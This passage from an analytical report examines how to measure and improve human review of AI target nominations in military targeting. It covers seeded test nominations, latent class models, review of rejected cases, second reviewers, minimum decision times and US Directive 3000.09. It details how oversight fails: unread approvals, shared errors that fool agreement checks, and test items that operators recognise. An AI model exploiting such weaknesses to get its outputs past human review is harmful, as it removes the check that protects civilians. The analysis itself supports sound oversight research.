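Measuring the effect of a rising request rate takes even more seeded invalid nominations, because each rate needs its own sample. With 60 in quiet hours and 60 in busy hours, an increase in F from 15% to 30% would barely be statistically significant. Pooling data across operators would give an answer sooner but hide differences between them.

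Comparing individual airport screeners also takes large samples. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 took 93 to 189 tests per screener, depending on the half-year. Reaching 0.9, which they consider ideal when a score has consequences for the screener, took 357 to 728.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so the test needs valid nominations too. Many airport systems have this weakness because they add fictional items to real bags and can't determine whether an alarm about an ordinary bag is false. Showing complete stored images, with and without threats, solves the problem. A targeting unit could likewise seed complete nominations, both valid and erroneous, and estimate H as well as F.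 Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 for a test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't.

The choice of invalid nominations matters as much as their number. An empty field would be too easy, because few such errors get past the software's filter. The software's past nominations that investigators later found invalid would be better, though they would measure detection only for the kinds of error someone has already discovered.

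An analyst can check the seeded result against the approval log. In the first example, the log and the post-strike assessments imply that F is at least 57%. If seeded nominations in the same period gave an F of 15%, the two results could not both be correct for real nominations. The seeded items might be too easy, operators might be recognising them, or the assessments might be wrong.

### Keeping seeded items away from weapons

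Missing a fictional gun in airport screening endangers nobody, but approving a fictional target could start an attack, so adding fictional targets to live nominations would need much stronger safeguards.

The safest arrangement would keep usable coordinates out of seeded nominations. The operator's screen could show a plausible location, while the message behind it contained nothing a weapon could use. The system should also release an approved nomination only after a separate register confirms that it is real. If the register failed, a genuine strike would be delayed, whereas a system that only blocked nominations on a list of fakes could release a fake if the list failed.

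People can bypass software, as in the trials where a soldier relayed approved targets by phone. The system would therefore have to tell the operator that an item was seeded as soon as they decided on it, before they could tell anyone else. Commanders and lawyers later in the approval process would need the same warning. A unit should suspend seeding if its weapons can fire without a further command, or if an unanswered nomination counts as approved.

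Testing operators on recorded queues away from live operations would remove the danger, but they would know they were being tested. The results would probably show what they can do when trying hard, which is still useful as an upper limit on their everyday performance.

Operators may recognise seeded items even in a live queue. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners inspect images from an airport's projection system. About one image in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. Odd angles made items easier to detect, but seeming to pass through other objects did not. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without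 the odd angles.

The distortion could be larger for nominations. Suppose operators recognise a third of seeded invalid items, perhaps from an old image date or the wrong weather, and always reject them. An F of 30% on the rest would then be measured as 20%. Repeating items adds to the problem. Detection of projected threats rose over the four years of Buser and colleagues' study, and they could not tell whether screeners had improved or become familiar with the images.

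Seeding test nominations can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. An operator who expects tests may mistake a real nomination for one and approve it carelessly, believing that nothing will happen.

### Two reviewers and no answer key

Another approach needs no cases of known validity. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate several observers' error rates from the pattern of their agreements and disagreements. A year later Hui and Walter did the same for medical tests given to groups with different rates of disease. Both methods use latent class models, so called because the true class of each case, here valid or invalid, is hidden.

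Suppose that two reviewers judge every nomination separately, and that nominations come in two streams, perhaps from different sensors. There are six unknowns: H₁ and F₁ for the first reviewer, H₂ and F₂ for the second, and the valid shares of the two streams, π₁ and π₂. In stream i, the possible outcomes include:

both approve: πᵢH₁H₂ + (1 − πᵢ)F₁F₂

only the first approves: πᵢH₁(1 − H₂) + (1 − πᵢ)F₁(1 − F₂)

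only the second approves: πᵢ(1 − H₁)H₂ + (1 − πᵢ)(1 − F₁)F₂

The share that both reject follows from the other three, so each stream gives three equations and two streams give six. The two streams must have different shares of valid targets, or the second stream's equations would only repeat the first's. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that one stream is enough with three reviewers, because it gives seven equations for seven unknowns.

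The equations have a second solution that swaps the labels "valid" and "invalid". *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that outside knowledge usually shows which solution is correct. For targets, the analyst would choose the solution in which reviewers approve valid nominations more often than invalid ones.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: the two groups have different rates of disease, each test performs equally well in both groups, and the tests' errors are independent given an animal's true disease status.

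Target approval probably violates both assumptions. People approve more readily when errors are rare, so the same reviewer may have a higher F in the stream with more valid nominations. Both reviewers also see the software's label and often the same picture or intelligence file, so what misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

The second violation can badly distort the result. Suppose that 90% of one stream and 60% of the other are valid, and that each reviewer approves 95% of valid nominations, independently of the other. One invalid nomination in five comes with a file so convincing that both reviewers always approve it. Each approves 12.5% of the other invalid ones independently, which makes F 0.30 overall. Solving the six equations as though all errors were independent gives these estimates:

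| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| d′ | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| π, first stream | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| π, second stream | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The model has counted most of the convincing but invalid nominations as valid because both reviewers approved them. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the fit, which is perfect because six unknowns can reproduce six numbers exactly.

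Chang and Zhang prove a more general version of this point for AI agents. If all the agents judge from the same internal picture of an item, their outputs can't show whether that picture is correct, however many agents there are. In that case, a latent class model measures each agent against the shared picture instead of the truth. For example, ten reviewers who all relied on the outdated record of the Minab school would have agreed with one another.

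Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect of shared errors among AI models that judge other systems' answers. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared errors.

Newer models try to allow for shared errors. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors that can influence all the judges, such as a preference for long answers, and *JABER* (2026) allows that agreement may reflect a shared bias. But every extra factor adds unknowns. When *MetaBayesDTA* (2022) allowed for dependence between a questionnaire and the reference tests used to check it, the data could not identify all the parameters without a further assumption, and the accuracy estimates fell.

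Known cases can provide a starting point for estimating error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples to start a Dawid–Skene analysis of two AI classifiers. The method alternated between estimating the probability of each label from the classifiers' error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those probabilities, until the results settled. Seeded or independently investigated nominations could serve the same purpose for human reviewers.

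Latent class models can also require a lot of data. For a cattle tuberculosis test that detects 70% of infections, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would be needed to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. Target approval could require a quite different number of samples, but two people would have to review every nomination in the sample, which is hard to arrange when operators are already short of time.

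### Expert review of rejected nominations

The third remedy is to have experts investigate a random sample of nominations later, including rejected ones. Knowing the truth about rejections fills the gap left by post-strike assessment. If R is the share of rejected nominations that were valid, then

π = AV + (1 − A)R

In the first example, an R of 0.33 gives a π of 0.90 and a d′ of about 1.7, while an R of 0.73 gives a π of 0.92 and a d′ of about 0.8. If V is accurate, investigating about 100 rejected nominations would give R to within 10 percentage points and therefore π to within half a point. A random sample of the whole queue would have to be more than a hundred times as large for the same precision, because most of it would be approvals.

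Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) calls this partial verification. Leaving out the unverified patients biases estimates of the first test's accuracy.

Suppose the operator from the first worked example reviews 1,000 nominations instead of 100, approving 855 valid and 30 invalid ones and rejecting 45 valid and 70 invalid ones. Experts investigate all 885 approvals but only 23 of the 115 rejections, and find that 9 of the 23 were valid. Counting only the investigated cases gives an F of 30/44, or 0.68, more than twice the true value of 0.30.

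A correction by the statisticians Begg and Greenes scales each group back up to its full size. Each investigated rejection stands for five, which restores the 45 valid and 70 invalid ones, and F is again 0.30. The correction assumes that, among nominations with the same decision, the experts choose at random which ones to investigate. If they choose rejections that already look suspicious, or only those with good video, the scaled-up figures will be wrong. Multiple imputation, which fills in missing results from everything recorded about similar cases, can allow for such reasons only if they were recorded.

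Machine-learning researchers call a related problem "selective labels". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank that must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Targeting is harder in one respect, because the truth can remain unknown after either decision. An attack may destroy the evidence, and a vehicle rejected as a target may drive away.

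Standard statistical corrections for selection often fail here, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018). One difficulty is that if the truth is never available for a whole class of nominations, no weighting of the other cases can replace it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome, and that no unrecorded information affects which outcomes become known. A random sample from the whole log meets these conditions by design, provided that the experts can resolve the sampled cases.

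Investigators won't be able to resolve some cases. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients whose chance of recovery can't be observed because of doctors' treatment decisions. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' opinions, separately from patients with clear outcomes. Investigators of nominations could likewise assess unresolved cases separately, using expert opinion, and report how much H and F would change if all of these cases were valid or all were invalid.

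The experts should also judge approved and rejected targets by the same standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for broken elbows, in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and those who tested negative a phone call. Some patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway. Correcting the estimates with these X-rays lowered the test's apparent ability to rule out a fracture below the level the researchers wanted. Judging approved targets from strike video and rejected ones from weeks of surveillance would create the same kind of bias. To add anything, the experts would need evidence that the operator lacked, and they should not know what the operator or the software decided.

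### Comparing operators without knowing π

Some comparisons between operators don't require knowing which rejections were correct. If a unit divides one queue among its operators at random, π is the same for all of them, even if nobody knows its value.

Suppose one operator approves 95% of nominations and 93% of those approvals are valid, while another approves 90% and 97% of those approvals are valid. For every 100 nominations, the second operator approves about 4 fewer invalid targets and 1 fewer valid one. The second operator is therefore better whenever K, the harm of a false approval relative to a wrong rejection, is above about 0.27. This holds for any π and doesn't require knowing either operator's d′.

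*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Gentzkow, Chan and Yu, 2021) applies a similar idea to radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Patients were assigned almost at random, so differences between radiologists could reveal something about both their skill and their preferences. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that the study covered more than 4 million potential cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

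*The role of diagnostic skill*, from Microeconomic Insights, reports that less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often, apparently because they thought missing a case was worse than treating a healthy patient. An operator's high approval rate might similarly reflect poor discrimination as well as a lax attitude.

A unit could also use random division to measure the effect of the request rate, by sending some operators more nominations from the same queue than others and comparing their results. This would work as long as assessors judged everyone's strikes equally well. Comparing a quiet month with a busy one would be less reliable, because a looser software threshold could have both increased the number of nominations and lowered π.

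### Decision times and agreement

Decision times are much easier to collect than the truth about targets, and they can indicate skipped inspections and set a minimum for F. If operators approve 40% of all nominations faster than anyone could open the file, regardless of validity, F is at least 0.40. But a long decision time doesn't prove that the operator was looking at the file. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, recorded several signs of weakening oversight at once, including eye movements and physical responses, because the signs were too varied to rely on any single one.

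High agreement between operators is not strong evidence of sensitivity either. Two operators who each approve 95% of nominations at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Agreement above that level means they are responding to something in common, which could be the software's confidence score.

Disagreement is more informative. When two reviewers give different answers to the same question, exactly one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. In the first stream of the latent class example, the reviewers disagree on 10.3% of nominations, so their average error rate must be at least 5%. The true rate is 7.5% because they both get some nominations wrong, mostly the invalid ones with convincing files.

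Fast approvals and disagreements are still good cases for the experts to review first. The experts would also need to review a random sample of the slow, unanimous decisions, where any mistakes the reviewers shared would be, and the analyst would then weight each group to correct for how heavily it was sampled.

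## Changes to procedure and display that alter approval decisions

A unit that can measure H and F can also test whether a new procedure improves them. A remedy may lower false approvals by raising the operator's sensitivity, moving the criterion, or reducing the number of nominations approved unseen.

| Change | What it mainly alters | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the recommendation | Approvals without inspection | A full inspection of every item |
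| Evidence without a recommendation | Criterion | About two thirds more per decision in one experiment |
| Seeded errors with feedback | Criterion | Half as many items again, at the dose tested |
| Second reviewer | Criterion, and sensitivity if the reviewers' errors differ | Up to double |
| Fewer nominations | Sensitivity | None, but the operator never sees some valid targets |
| Minimum decision time | Approvals without inspection | The wait itself |

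### Judging before the recommendation appears

Operators who must answer before they see the software's recommendation can't copy it. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment, time pressure did not impair the performance of people who received the aid's advice after inspecting the image.

People who have already answered tend to keep their answer, whether or not the advice they then receive is good. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing an incorrect AI rating (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%).

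Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that doesn't ask anyone to weigh advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right with probability P, the AI is right with probability A, and all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

PA + P²(1 − A) + P(1 − P)A

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using answers that people gave without advice. Across ten data sets, it was correct 4.45 percentage points more often than people who had the AI's advice. A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. In the five data sets that allowed a comparison by skill, the weakest third of performers gained 8 percentage points and the best third gained 1.9.

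The gain seems to come more from a shift in the criterion than from better discrimination. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. Treated as acceptance rates, these figures give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.3, compared with 0.4 and +0.6 for people who received advice. Siding with the AI more often helped because the AI was usually right. On the pooled figures, always siding with the AI would have been right just as often (62%) without a second person.

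Hiding the recommendation is harder in a queue of nominations, because the software recommended every item in it. The queue would have to include some objects the software had not nominated, with the same safeguards as seeded nominations. This would also expose operators who approve without looking, since they would approve those objects too. But each extra item would leave less time for the real nominations.

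### A second reviewer

Berger and colleagues' procedure would make a targeting unit more lenient. The software's nomination already counts as a vote of "valid", so one person's approval is enough, and a second person decides only if the first rejects the target. A unit worried about false approvals would want to require both people to approve.

The next table applies these rules to 100 nominations, 90 of them valid. Both reviewers have the H of 0.95 and F of 0.30 from the first worked example. In the last row, one in five invalid nominations has a file that convinces every reviewer, as in the earlier latent class example.

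| Rule | H | F | False approvals | Wrong rejections | Second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator decides | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Either may approve | 1.00 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 88.5 |
| Both must approve, shared convincing files | 0.90 | 0.21 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 88.5 |

If errors are independent, requiring two approvals is worthwhile when K, the harm of a false approval relative to a wrong rejection, is above about 2. With the shared files, K has to be above about 5. The pair's d′ with those files is about 2.1, no better than one operator's 2.17, so the second review only makes the unit stricter.

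In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI more than half the time, presumably because the same cases mislead both people and machines. If the second reviewer can see the first one's approval, the two reviewers share another cue.

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers can increase errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed students' judgements of whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous "blast" cells. When only 10% of the images showed blast cells, individuals missed an average of 51% of those images, and majorities of seven missed more. A majority vote amplifies the reviewers' more common response, so it would also raise F if each reviewer approved more than half of the invalid nominations.

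Two operators could instead split the queue and take twice as long over each nomination. In the worked case for the speed–accuracy function, splitting a queue of 360 requests an hour gives each operator 20 seconds per nomination and a d′ of 1.3. If both operators review every nomination, each has 10 seconds and a d′ of 0.55, and even ideal pooling of their independent impressions would raise d′ to only 0.8. At 60 requests an hour, double review gives a higher d′ than splitting the queue, 3.3 compared with 2.5. The two arrangements give the same d′ when splitting the queue would allow each operator about 50 seconds per nomination.

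### Evidence without a recommendation, and explanations

Some designers would remove the recommendation and instead help the operator examine the evidence for and against each possibility. Benk and Miller tested such a display in a word-puzzle experiment and found that its users' criterion was 0.09 lower than that of people working unaided, which was not a significant difference. A recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19. Pairing the recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives did not help, as the criterion still fell by 0.21.

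People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the training and test phases, but those with the evidence-only display did not. Knowledge of the task improved people's d′ but did not affect their criterion, so experience may not protect operators from this shift.

Decisions took 48.5 seconds with the evidence-only display and 28.9 with the bare recommendation. At those speeds, an operator would complete 74 decisions an hour instead of 125. Accuracy was no higher with the evidence-only display, although d′ improved most between phases in that group. The case for the display is also weaker than the significance tests suggest, because its criterion differed from that of the bare recommendation by only 0.10, which is probably within the range of chance.

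Explanations combined with cues about uncertainty moved the criterion furthest in Benk and Miller's experiment, by 0.34. The same shift would raise F from 0.30 to 0.43 for the operator in the first worked example. But the effect may not be general. Berger and colleagues examined 16 sets of conditions with explanations and found no clear overall change in discrimination or readiness to accept advice. Dermatologists were also no more accurate with explanations than with plain advice.

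How a display labels its evidence may matter as much as whether it explains the recommendation. When Chen and colleagues tagged each piece of evidence with the option it described, their AI overseers' odds of rejecting a sound recommendation fell by about two thirds. Longer accounts of checking still made some overseers more suspicious. Nobody has tested these tags on people approving targets, but labelling each photograph with its date and the building it shows would take an operator almost no time.

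### Seeded errors with feedback

Seeded nominations can change the operator's criterion as well as measure it. Operators who regularly see invalid items, and learn immediately that they were invalid, have less reason to expect the next one to be valid. This could counter the shift towards approval that occurs when invalid nominations are rare.

Epping and colleagues tested the idea with 290 people in contests on a medical labelling platform. Participants got immediate feedback on a third of the images, which were known cases, and no feedback on the rest, 20% of which showed blast cells. When blasts also made up 20% of the known cases, participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When half of the known cases were blasts, participants missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, which brought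 the two error rates much closer together.

Participants won prizes only for their performance on the known cases, so they had a strong reason to adjust to that mix, and operators might adjust less. The pattern also looks like a criterion shift, which in targeting would mean more wrong rejections.

Suppose that 10% of real nominations are invalid, and that a third of the queue consists of seeded items, half of them invalid. Then 23% of the items the operator sees are invalid. An operator who uses the best criterion for that mix will act as if K were 2.7 times its stated value, or about 8 instead of 3. Seeding could therefore enforce a strict threshold, since people in Zheng and colleagues' dot experiment responded more to frequencies than to payoffs. But seeding would make operators too strict if they were already strict enough.

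When an operator handles 180 real requests an hour, seeding a third of the queue cuts the time per item from 20 seconds to 13 and lowers d′ from 1.3 to 0.85 in the worked case. At 30 real requests an hour, d′ falls by less than 0.1. It would be better to run short bursts of seeded items in quiet periods, as Wolfe's group did with luggage, though it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

A unit could also leave operators' judgements alone and move the threshold afterwards. Epping and colleagues had some participants state the probability, p, that a cell was a blast, and converted it to a corrected probability, f, with the formula

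ln[f/(1 − f)] = a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b

The values of a and b come from the known cases. Averaging nine corrected judgements and then correcting the average reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The miss rate with nine simple yes-or-no votes was 28%.

Correcting one person's judgements without pooling them raised misses to 58%, because blasts were rare and the researchers called a cell a blast only when its corrected probability was above one half. For targets, the unit could base the cut-off on the stakes, approving a nomination only if its corrected probability of being valid exceeded K/(1 + K).

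### Fewer nominations

Most of these remedies add work, but a cap on requests gives operators more time for each request. Such a cap is a form of what Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Systemic oversight can change the software or the way people work with it, while real-time oversight corrects single outputs.

The cap would do least harm if it removed the software's lowest-confidence nominations, which amounts to raising the software's threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, raising the threshold so that the software nominates 1% of invalid objects instead of 5% cuts the nominations from 877 to 380. Suppose that one operator has just under five hours to review them, keeps c at 0, and makes errors that are independent of the software's.

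| Software's threshold | Seconds each | d′ | Valid targets approved | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1.3 | 300 | 121 |
| 1% | 46 | 2.2 | 246 | 13 |

The stricter threshold prevents 108 false approvals but loses 54 valid targets. Part of the improvement comes from the extra time, and part from the software, which removes 380 invalid objects before the operator sees them.

Such a cap depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

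### Minimum decision times

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the requirement for operational need, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming projectiles.

The figure is based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers needed at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of the situation, and extra time helped up to about seven seconds. The proposal's upper limit comes from research on combat identification, in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification worse.

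Neither kind of evidence applies well to target approval. A driver looks up at a road that is already in view, while an operator may have to open a file and find a building in a photograph. The combat research concerned outdated information, which is a different problem from spending ten seconds thinking about current information.

The sensitivity that a five-second minimum guarantees depends on how long the inspection takes. Rieger and colleagues' novices reached a sensitivity of 1.96 when they searched luggage images for five seconds. In the worked case for target approval, the operator needs five seconds to find the object, so d′ is still zero at the minimum. It reaches 1 after 15 seconds and 2 after 37 seconds.

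The five-second floor would rarely slow anyone down either. Even if it applied to each nomination in turn, an operator could approve 720 an hour, twice as many as the busiest operator in the worked case. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that each of Lavender's targets was a man, which is four times the floor.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of inspection. A nomination that has waited in a queue for an hour would satisfy the rule before anyone opened it, and an operator could wait five seconds and then approve fifty nominations at once. A better rule would time each nomination separately from when the operator opens its file, and set the minimum from measured performance on that kind of target.

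A mandatory wait before each decision would remove one reason to skip inspections, because approving a request unread would no longer save time. It would not ensure that operators inspect the target, since they could spend the wait answering the radio. If the wait applied only to approvals, rejecting would be quicker, which might push hurried operators towards rejecting.

Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that the proposed five-second minimum might not have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The group puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure is about a minute, which would mean the crew already had far longer than the minimum. The group says commanders should raise the minimum where there are many civilians or targets are ambiguous.

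### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Current US policy sets no minimum review time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a maximum request rate or a tolerable rate of false approvals.

Several of the directive's requirements could affect d′. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily and tell which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The armed services must certify operators' training and must test systems under realistic conditions. Such a test could measure H and F at different request rates, but the directive doesn't require this.

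The directive generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not require this for semi-autonomous weapons, including those that cue and prioritise targets for an operator who keeps control over which to engage. A weapon that fires only at nominations a person has approved would probably count as semi-autonomous, even if the person approved them all by default. Software that nominates targets but isn't part of a weapon system may fall outside the directive altogether.

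The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. In the terms used here, it rules out an infinite K but does not specify how large K should be.

The phrase about human judgement dates from the 2012 version. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and that changing it would have been very significant. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up the directive's ambiguities. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an operator could comply by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it.

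A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, which Small Wars Journal (2026) called the pivotal near-term step on autonomy. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what would offset them if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

### When delay or human review adds harm

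In missile defence, a few seconds of inspection can cost the lives of the people under attack. Suppose that a delay loses a share q of valid engagements and lowers F by ΔF. It reduces expected loss only if

K > πq/[(1 − π)ΔF]

Suppose 99% of the tracks labelled as missiles really are missiles, and a delay loses a tenth of the interceptions but cuts the false-alarm rate, F, from 1 to 0.5. The delay is worthwhile only if K, the harm of a mistaken shot relative to that of a missed target, is above about 20. That is implausible if a missile that gets through would kill as many people as a mistaken shot. For a parked vehicle that would escape only 1% of the time during the delay, with π (the share of nominations that are real targets) at 0.90 and a fall in F of 0.3, the delay is worthwhile if K is above 0.3.

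US Directive 3000.09 already waives the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as the weapons select equipment and not people as targets. The five-second proposal likewise exempts the interception of incoming munitions from its delay. But an exemption that depends on the machine's own label would apply even when that label is wrong. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the crew might have been exempt from the delay in the kind of case that the proposal cites to justify it.

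Human oversight can also introduce errors, as Gaube and colleagues warn, and so make a good machine's results worse. If two people are each right 72% of the time, a machine is right 95% of the time, and all three judge independently, Berger and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of 90% when the second person settles disagreements between the first person and the machine. That is better than either person alone but worse than the machine alone. With software that accurate, human review can be justified only if people catch errors that matter more than the ones they add, or have evidence the software lacks.
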